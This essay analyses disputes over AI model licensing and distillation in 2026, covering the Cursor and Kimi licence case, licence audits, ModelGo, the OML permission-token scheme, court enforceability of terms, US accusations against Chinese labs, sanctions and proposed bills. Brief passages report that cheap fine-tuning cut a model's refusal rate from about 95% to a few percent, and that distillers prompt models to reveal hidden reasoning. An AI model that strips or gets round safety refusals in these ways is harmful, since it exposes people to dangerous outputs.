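The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026 concerned a single sentence in a licence. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) starts from the ordinary MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Like Kimi K3's licence, the version for Kimi K2.5 also requires a commercial product that uses the model or a derivative and takes in more than $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, reproduces this condition. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion in November 2025, which is more than $80 million a month, and its interface gave the model's name as "Composer 2".

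Composer 2's parent model was identified without a fingerprint. A user reportedly noticed Kimi's name in a web address that Cursor's software used to reach the model, and posted it on X. Another user raised the finding on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted the licence condition and asked the company to confirm or deny it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also credits users with the discovery, while The Decoder credits Moonshot's staff. Cursor could have kept Kimi's name out of the web address by renaming the model on its servers.

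Cursor then confirmed the connection. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That additional training may explain why Composer 2 scored differently from Kimi K2.5 on benchmarks, but it does not exempt Cursor from the licence, which covers "any derivative works" however much the user has added.

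Cursor got its commercial licence through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. Moonshot had authorised the arrangement and congratulated Cursor on the launch. Yuskeselieva, in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, concludes from the public record that the companies seem to have resolved the matter between themselves, but leaves open whether Cursor had met the attribution requirement. The agreement with Fireworks may have replaced the duty to display the name, but neither company's statement made clear whether it did.

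Moonshot got public credit within days and without a lawsuit. This supports the view that licences can work even when nobody knows whether a court would enforce them. But Cursor had a reputation to protect and a supplier it presumably wanted to keep. A company without those incentives could have ignored the complaints, and the case doesn't show what a court would then have done.

### How terms disappear as models spread

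Cursor's licence condition was at least easy to find. RedMonk (2026) reports that almost 70% of models on Hugging Face carry no licence. Someone who builds on one of these models has no terms to follow and, if copyright covers weights, no permission to build on it.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared licences across 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives, and found that they differed in 15%. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Gemma, to more permissive ones. A change isn't always a breach, since Apache 2.0 lets people release their own modifications on other terms. But someone who relabels a Llama derivative as Apache misleads the next user into thinking that Meta's conditions don't apply.

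In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications that load a model from Hugging Face, and compared each application's licence with the model's. By their count, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence.

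The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Applying the EU's compatibility rules to the same links gave 3.2%, and the rules from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those older rules miss the special conditions in AI licences, especially the duty to pass on the original terms. That is a fair criticism, but many of these programs may contain only an instruction to download the model from Hugging Face, not the weights themselves. In that case, their developers may not be distributing the model, and that duty may not apply. The study is better evidence that licence terms get lost as models are reused than that a third of users break the law.

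A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, whose conditions are much easier to meet. These licences require people who redistribute the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models came without the text. Of the applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept its notice. Large companies sometimes leave out the text too. A user of Google's Gemma 4 pointed out in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* that the page for one version named the Apache licence but didn't include it.

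Jewitt and colleagues warn that such reuse may fall outside the licence and so infringe copyright. If weights have no copyright, users don't face that risk, but developers have to rely on contract. The missing text then becomes a problem for them, because it is hard to show that someone agreed to terms they never received.

### ModelGo's attempt at a better licence

In a 2025 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Duan, Du and colleagues blame much of the non-compliance on the licences themselves, because developers borrow licences for software or creative works that don't fit models. Licence conflicts build up as people combine models and data, and later users often can't resolve them because they don't know everything that went into a model.

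*They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MixLoRA, a fine-tuned model with an Apache licence. Its developers started from Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, and trained on a dataset whose terms forbid commercial use. A business that saw only the Apache label would think it was free to sell a product based on MixLoRA.

The title of their paper refers to the GPL, a "copyleft" software licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A developer might choose the GPL to keep improved versions of a model open. But the GPL's definitions were written for software, and version 3 doesn't treat running a program as an online service as distribution. A company can therefore improve a GPL-licensed model, offer it only through a website and keep the new weights to itself.

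ModelGo, the set of licences that Duan and colleagues propose, works like Creative Commons. A developer can choose to require credit, forbid commercial use, forbid sharing derivatives, allow sharing only on the same terms, or ban a list of uses. The licences define derivatives in terms that fit machine learning and can cover access through a chatbot. According to NUS's *ModelGo License* page, some versions also require people who publish a model's outputs as a dataset to credit the model. The licences come with a program that takes a description of how someone built a model, works out which rights each step needs, and reports conflicts. For example, it might warn that a dataset's licence forbids commercial release of the finished model.

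Copyleft may be hard to extend to distillation. When Duan submitted ModelGo licences to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, the lawyer Pamela Chestek doubted that copyleft could work where people use a model to train new ones or to generate synthetic data. She warned in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (Chestek, 2025) that it "can easily become unmanageable". A developer who trains on web pages containing text from fifty copyleft models might owe fifty sets of duties, some of them incompatible, without being able to tell which model produced which text.

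Duan and colleagues also raise three objections to their own position: copyright may not cover models, people who never accepted a licence may not have to follow it, and distillation may not create a derivative work. ModelGo's clearer definitions help users who want to comply, and they could matter a great deal if courts decide that copyright covers weights. But the definitions can't create that right or bind someone who never agreed to the licence.

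### Making the model itself demand permission

If a licence can't bind everyone who has the model file, perhaps the owner can make the file useless without permission. In *OML* (short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal"), Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) try to design such a model. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computer, but each request would need the owner's approval.

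In the ideal design, a user who wants to submit a question x first computes a short code from it, h(x), and sends only the code to the owner. The owner combines it with a secret key k and returns a permission token:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then gives the model both the question and the token. The answer is almost as good as the original model's if the token is right, and much worse if it is wrong. Each token works for only one question, so the user can't reuse it, and the owner can charge for each request without reading it.

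If the developer simply adds a step that checks the token before the model runs, a user who has the whole file can delete that step and keep the model. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the weights that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if a powerful form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for the model in question. Nobody can yet apply such scrambling to a large model at a practical speed, and Cheng and colleagues expect the full scheme to take years of research.

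They also prove that no version can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. Permitted answers teach the attacker how the model behaves. Under certain assumptions, an attacker can train a copy with average squared error of at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, after collecting

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures how complex the model is and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number in the formula. An owner could use it to limit how many tokens each customer gets, but staying below the limit doesn't guarantee safety, since an attacker may need far fewer answers to copy one narrow skill. In other words, even a perfect lock on the weights would leave the owner exposed to distillation.

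OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects and penalises unauthorised use but doesn't block it. The owner hides fingerprints in the model, which are secret questions with distinctive answers, and customers put up collateral that they can lose if the owner catches them cheating. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security". It could work against a customer who runs a public service that the owner can test, but it does little about someone who uses the model privately or never put up collateral. Cheng and colleagues also list resistance to further training as an open problem.

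### Would a court enforce the terms?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist, and Mark Lemley, a law professor, think courts would probably refuse to enforce many AI terms, and that bans on building rivals are the weakest. They don't dispute that online terms can form a contract. US courts generally enforce terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. A box marked "I agree" is usually enough notice, but a link the user could easily miss usually isn't.

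Their main argument is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and copyright law is federal. Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, even for some material that copyright leaves unprotected. Without this rule, a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone. Courts disagree, however, about when a contract creates an equivalent right.

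In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence, included in a software box, that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because they bind only the parties to the contract, not everyone. Many courts still follow this approach. The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

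Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost the same situation. OpenAI doesn't own ChatGPT's answers, and its terms leave any rights in them to the user, but the company still wants to control what the user makes from them.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) adds a broader form of pre-emption, which applies when a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if it isn't equivalent to copyright. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. X sued over its terms of use, although the posts belonged to its users and X had only a non-exclusive licence to show them. Judge William Alsup, in a California federal court, rejected the claims based on collecting and selling the data, fearing that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". He gave three reasons. X wanted to exclude others from material without having the right to do so. Its terms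 would have overridden fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. They would also have put facts and other free material under private control.

According to Henderson and Lemley, all three reasons apply to bans on training rival models, and AI companies would be awkward plaintiffs because they defend their own training on other people's work as fair use while their terms deny competitors the same defence. A company that sued and lost might strengthen the law of pre-emption. If it won, the ruling might help websites enforce terms that forbid AI companies to copy them.

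The risk varies with the clause. The table gives Henderson and Lemley's predictions in simplified form.

| Court's approach | Ban on training rivals | Fee for commercial use | Ban on harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProCD* | Probably valid | Valid | Probably valid |
| *ML Genius* | Probably invalid | Uncertain | May be valid |
| *X Corp.* | Probably invalid | Doubtful | Should be valid, but open to challenge |

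Competition law adds another risk for terms that bar customers from competing. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court held that a company had misused its copyright by making customers promise not to develop a competing product for 99 years. Courts are also more suspicious of such promises than of a company's refusal to deal with a competitor.

Even a valid clause may achieve little. If a customer shares a model's answers and a third company trains on them, the third company has broken no promise. If the customer does the distilling, it may have paid the normal price for every query, and the provider has to prove some further loss. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies' terms decide which uses of AI to ban.

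### Replies to the critique

*X Corp.* is a weaker precedent than it may look. Other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge, and the posts Bright Data collected were public, whereas a closed model's answers go to a customer who has signed up. Alsup also said the ruling wasn't about contracts that sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. An AI developer could therefore sign contracts with its largest customers that include a right to inspect training records and a reasonable agreed sum for breach. The agreed sum would deal with the problem of proving loss, but the contracts wouldn't deal with third parties or customers who lie about who they are. The case also left room for claims based on harm to computers instead of copying. In November 2024, the court let X go ahead with an amended claim of trespass to its servers.

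In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) describes contracts as a workaround that AI companies already use to decide who keeps the benefit of what a model learns. McCabe argues that lasting advantage in today's market comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training, fine-tuning and feedback. Copyright has no ready category for this value, so businesses that work together have good reason to agree in advance how to divide it. This argument supports deals between known partners more strongly than terms that a provider imposes on millions of users.

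Others defend licences without relying on courts. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) says that licences restricting how people use a model are better at establishing norms than at binding anyone. Cursor's quick admission fits this view, as does the tendency of large companies' lawyers to avoid models with unclear terms. But norms work best on companies that want to be seen to comply, so they are a poor defence against deliberate extraction.

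Terms that courts won't enforce can still do harm, because a researcher or small company may obey them rather than pay a lawyer to check whether they are valid. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage honest research. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose that the law should void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Under such a rule, a developer would take a risk by adding a possibly unenforceable ban on rivals to its contract, and might do better to ask for a fee.

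## The view that extraction is theft and the state should punish it

Terms of use bind only the customers who accepted them, and a developer that wins in court may never collect damages from a company in China. Some US officials and legislators therefore want the federal government to treat mass extraction as theft and punish it directly.

Part of their case is economic. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one legislator called staying ahead "incredibly expensive" for US companies and said distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies that distil on an industrial scale develop leading models much sooner and for less money. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, went further in testimony to Congress and presented distillation as theft backed by the Chinese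 state.

The other part concerns security. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China warned about the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. A US developer had reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' finding that spending an estimated $4,400 cut the share of harmful requests the Zhipu model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is good evidence that a published model can be dangerous, but weaker evidence against distillation, because people can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too, and because it doesn't show where Zhipu's model got its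 skill.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was about 1% of the total, although a House committee had singled it out in 2025 as "highly likely" to have distilled unlawfully.

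In June, in a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest known distillation campaign against it. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Alibaba for comment but had received none when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation from the same four companies to StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. This goes further than alleging that distillation took place, and researchers still disagree about how much it helps a rival.

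China's government rejects the allegations. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Foreign Ministry, called the White House's version of them "groundless" on 24 April, and according to SC Media the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. The companies have said less, but DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data might have contained text those models had generated.

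Chen and Zhang also quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies used lawful data. They note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on their books without permission. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to accuse others, but it isn't evidence about who sent 16 million prompts to Claude.

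### What outsiders can check

Anyone who accuses a company of training a model on Claude's answers has to show that someone sent the queries, that this person worked for the company, and that the company used the answers in training. Anthropic's account records are good evidence of the queries and may help to show who sent them, but they can't show that the company trained a model on the answers.

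Anthropic has published totals and company names but not the records behind them, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. The three agencies give more detail, listing the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot each allegedly distilled and the skills each company was after, such as legal work, software engineering and mathematics. The lists don't include requests or account data.

Some of the detail is also hard to accept as printed. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already published R1 in January 2025. It may have used the newer models for later versions, but the dates can't all be right. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI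 released under the permissive Apache licence, so training on its answers would not ordinarily be unauthorised extraction. These slips don't refute the main charge, but they give readers reason to want to see the underlying records.

Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The House committees cite the agencies, and Mahmood cites Anthropic and an earlier House report. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, and the committees received classified briefings, but the public can't tell how much of that information is independent of the developers' accounts.

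The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is much less than direction or support, so this wording doesn't establish that the state backed the campaigns.

### Powers the government already has

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading US models. SC Media reports that he promised to work with US companies to identify such campaigns, build safeguards and decide on possible sanctions. The memorandum set a policy but imposed no penalties. The State Department then led an effort to raise the matter with other governments, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report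 carried by AsiaOne.

Congress had already passed a law that might apply. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the president to report regularly to Congress on foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of US trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. For each company in the report, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve that includes freezing its property in the United States, refusing export licences and banning Americans from investing in it. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest.

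This law fits the theft of a closed model's weight file well. It fits distillation only if a model's capabilities remain a trade secret when the developer sells answers to the public, which lawyers dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Before imposing such sanctions, someone in government would have to decide that distillation is theft of intellectual property.

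The Commerce Department can use its Entity List without settling that question. It can list a foreign company if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company US goods, software or technology that the export rules cover, and Commerce usually refuses. The worst consequence for an AI developer is losing legal access to advanced American chips.

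Zhipu (Z.ai) is an early test of listing, because Commerce put it on the list in January 2025 for other reasons. The agencies nevertheless allege that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its newest model is the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks yet released. Listing may have made chips scarcer or more expensive for Zhipu, but it evidently didn't stop the company from training a strong model. A listing also doesn't forbid Americans to download what the company publishes. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that as of October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

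### The bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would create a procedure aimed at extraction itself. Representative Bill Huizenga's draft directed the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly query American models and copy the results, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them. Under the 1977 law that grants those powers, a president who has declared a national emergency can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

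The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* describes the forbidden conduct as extracting "key technical features" of closed-source models that Americans own. On that description, the government could act without showing that copyright or trade secret law protects the model. The bill covers only closed models, so it would not help a developer whose published weights someone had reused in breach of their licence.

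The phrase "key technical features" could be hard to apply. A copied weight file plainly contains them, but it is debatable whether a student model trained on a million of Claude's answers has acquired any, even though it has learned to behave like Claude in some respects. The word "improper" would also have to distinguish a fraudulent campaign from an ordinary customer who trains a small model on answers it has paid for. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who compares finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan thinks information sharing among US developers would help.

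In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other bills rely on defence and competition. Johnson reports that a bipartisan bill introduced in October 2026 would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks and would bring companies together on cyber defence. The three agencies similarly recommend that developers detect suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer could receive worse answers without knowing it. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source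 AI race* (2026).

### Why supporters prefer sanctions to lawsuits

To win a lawsuit, a developer needs a legal right, a court with jurisdiction over the defendant, and evidence it is willing to show the other side. The government needs much less to impose sanctions. It can rely on secret intelligence, and it doesn't have to collect anything from the offender because it can enforce the sanctions against people and companies under its jurisdiction. An American chip supplier breaks US law if it ships to a listed company without a licence, and so does an American bank that handles the money of a company whose assets the president has frozen. Losing chips, investors and foreign customers may cost a company more than any damages award.

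The formula used earlier for registries, under which extraction becomes unprofitable once the penalty exceeds S / (d × p × e), shows how much this could matter. The table keeps the saving S at $50 million and assumes that the distiller is largely beyond the courts' reach. The probabilities are again invented. For sanctions, "proof" means convincing the responsible officials, and "enforcement" means that the government then acts.

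| Response | Detection | Proof | Enforcement | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $11.1 billion |
| Sanctions, if the government usually acts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $116 million |
| Sanctions, if it rarely acts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $926 million |

By 20 November 2026 the US government had publicly accused six companies, but according to AsiaOne it had not punished or restricted any Chinese AI company. Diplomacy is one likely reason. In April, Chan suggested that President Trump might not want to upset President Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that Trump took a notably warm tone when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. A developer with a good case can start a lawsuit whenever it likes, but it can't make the president impose sanctions, and the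 president can trade them away for something unrelated.

Sanctions can also hit the wrong company. They are quick because they allow secret evidence and a low standard of proof, but this leaves the accused little chance to correct a mistake. US courts sometimes step in. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Defense Department's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company for lack of evidence, and the department then withdrew it. But a small Chinese developer with no American lawyers might simply lose its suppliers.

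Open weights pose a further difficulty, because sanctions work by cutting business ties and a company can use a published model without having any ties to its developer. The House committees found that Airbnb and DoorDash both used Chinese models, but that neither had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Sanctions would have more effect under Moonshot's newer licences, which require large sellers of access to Kimi K3 to have a separate agreement, because a ban on dealings could stop American companies from signing one.

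### Tracing Chinese models in American products

This difficulty helps explain why the House committees paid so much attention to the users of Chinese models. Their joint report of 20 November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, followed a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says it covered the models' origin, data and training, and possible unauthorised distillation.

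The committees found that Chinese models were widely used but hard to track. By their count, these models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash said it had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way, a threshold it set at $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The committees also cited Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5.

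The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a user can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product. Models may be easier to replace, though. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost at once, and that the hardest case might take six months.

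The committees make twelve recommendations under five headings, including "Know What Is Running" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The second of these takes up only about one of the fifty pages, compared with about three for the first and five for sharing threat information and strengthening defences. In a separate report in April, the Select Committee had already accused China of stealing what it could not buy. According to The Edge Singapore, the report recommended that the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage" and impose penalties severe enough to deter it.

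The committees want a standard for disclosing a model's provenance and an AI bill of materials, the kind of ingredient list covered by voluntary guidelines the G7 published in May. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also lists proposals to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with narrow waivers.

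A provenance registry collects records in one place where others can search and challenge them, which a provenance standard and a bill of materials don't do on their own. Congress could create a registry by requiring companies to file their bills of materials with an agency.

Even then, the records might not reveal extraction. The committees want to know whether an American product contains a Chinese model, while Anthropic wants to know whether the Chinese model was trained on Claude's outputs. Cursor could truthfully name Kimi K2.5 as its parent model without knowing which other models' outputs were used to train Kimi. Only Moonshot could supply that information, and it would have little reason to admit to unauthorised distillation.

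The proposed bans are also a poor deterrent to extraction, because they depend on a developer's nationality rather than its conduct. A Chinese company that has distilled several American models would gain nothing by stopping, since it would lose the same federal business as one that has never distilled any. The bans would not affect an American company that distilled a rival's model. They make more sense as protection against dependence or hidden flaws, the committees' other concerns.

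The Trump administration is considering a milder measure. Three people told Reuters that officials at the Treasury and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making US companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. AsiaOne describes the aim as discouraging use of the models through "name and shame", without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea.

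A disclosure rule would need to specify how much retraining, if any, makes a Chinese model American. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Under Cisco's definition that model is still a descendant of Qwen, but a company might honestly think otherwise. The rule would also need to specify how much detail companies must disclose. Airbnb says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models, which may well be true even though a Chinese one handles tens of thousands of its customer exchanges a day.

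Shame may not be enough to change what companies buy. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Garbarino and Moolenaar accept that price and performance are driving the demand. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources.

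## The view that no new rights are needed

The US government can use its trade-secret sanctions against distillation only if it treats distillation as theft. Opponents think that would be a mistake, and that much of the harm would fall on American researchers and small companies. They object to a rule that would make it wrong to learn from a model's answers, however the learner got them, but they don't defend the use of fake accounts.

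### Where Sokhansanj locates the wrong

Sokhansanj argues that a distiller takes text rather than weights, so a charge of theft requires a property right in the text, and finds no such right. The model's answers mostly lack the human author that copyright requires, reading them doesn't put a patented method into practice, and anyone with an account can get them, so they are hardly secret.

Distillers often break the developer's terms of use. But developers write their own terms, so if every breach counted as theft, a developer could turn almost any conduct into theft by forbidding it.

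Sokhansanj argues that the serious wrong is how mass distillers get access to models. A company that gives false names, or returns through an intermediary after the developer has banned it, may break existing computer-crime law. Sokhansanj therefore thinks policy should target the deception. Congress could assure AI developers that sharing information about suspicious accounts won't breach antitrust law, and the government could map the networks that resell access and help developers build cases. Sokhansanj also accepts sanctions, but expects them to work better as punishment than as prevention.

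This approach leaves a gap. If one company buys a million answers under its own name and another buys the same million through 5,000 fake customers, their student models may be identical and cost the developer the same sales, but only the second company has done anything worse than break a contract. A third company that finds the answers in a public dataset may have done nothing wrong. Sokhansanj would regard much of this as competition, though a developer would see a loophole.

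Sokhansanj also concedes that the case would be different if distillers could get material that ordinary customers never see, such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but knows of no evidence that they do. But Lambert, who also opposes new rights, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese companies get their training data by prompting models through the programming interface to reveal hidden reasoning. If Lambert is right, Sokhansanj's exception may cover some actual distillation campaigns.

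### Lambert's objection and Guan's compromise

In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert asks people to stop saying "distillation attack" and to call the conduct jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving what its developer has blocked) or abuse. He fears the phrase will discredit a technique that nearly everyone uses. Lambert has helped build Olmo, a family of open models, at the research institute Ai2, which distilled it from a mixture of open and closed models. He thinks most start-ups and research groups have done something similar with Claude, GPT or Gemini.

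An example from Lambert shows how hard it would be to write a rule on distillation. A developer uses GPT to produce training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses the small model to convert a huge number of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the results. Lambert asks whether this last model is distilled from GPT. If the law treats it as distilled, one early use of GPT could affect every later model in the chain, but if it doesn't, a deliberate copier can avoid the rule by adding an intermediate step.

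In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Terry Guan of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes between authorised, independent and illicit distillation. Guan proposes a law that would expressly allow people to reverse-engineer publicly available outputs in good faith, and would also protect non-commercial research, audits and transformative uses. But companies that directly clone protected weights for profit would pay a levy under a short-term compulsory licence, which lets someone use a work without the owner's consent in return for a fee.

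Guan therefore does propose a new right, but only a short-lived right to payment. Much would depend on what counts as "good faith". If a distiller who lies about its identity is not acting in good faith, Guan's position is close to Sokhansanj's. Guan also makes every exemption conditional on transparency, so distillers might have to disclose their teacher models, as they would in a provenance registry.

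### Developers learned from other people's work

Some writers mocked Anthropic's complaint of February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, put the joke "How the turn tables" in the headline. Jenkins, in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, compared the company to a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the pier they share.

A serious argument for this view is that AI developers should be consistent. They defend training on books and websites as a kind of learning, and a student model learns from Claude's answers in much the same way. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds a comparison with reverse engineering. US courts allowed the software companies Accolade and Connectix to take apart Sega's and Sony's programs because they wanted to learn how the programs worked, not to copy their creative elements. A distiller also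 studies how a product behaves. But Accolade and Connectix had bought the products they studied, so the comparison helps an honest customer more than one who uses a false name.

Developers reply that they object only to certain kinds of distillation. Like Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can donate their labour to open-source software, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity that training requires. If the accusations are true, Artzi writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

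The argument from cost is weak, because authors and newspapers also paid to produce what AI developers trained on. The argument from deception is better, because a developer can consistently say that anyone may learn from material they obtained honestly rather than by fraud. Under that rule, it is wrong to use thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's answers, and also wrong to train on pirated books. The rule gives nobody a right over the answers themselves.

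### Who could still compete

Sokhansanj worries more about the AI industry becoming concentrated in a few companies. The leading developers have the most computing power and user data, and they have benefited from published research and open-source software. If they could also stop others from learning from their models, newcomers would lose one of the few cheap ways to catch up.

Contracts already restrict training on the outputs of some models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model independently but began the fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It could do this lawfully with a Chinese open-weight model, but the terms for GPT and Claude forbid using their outputs this way. A legal right over outputs would extend such bans to people who never signed a contract, and American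 companies would be more likely than Chinese ones to obey.

In *Podcast #21* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), Lambert estimates that American open-weight models are already eight to nine months behind the best closed models, while Chinese ones are four to six months behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is about six months behind.

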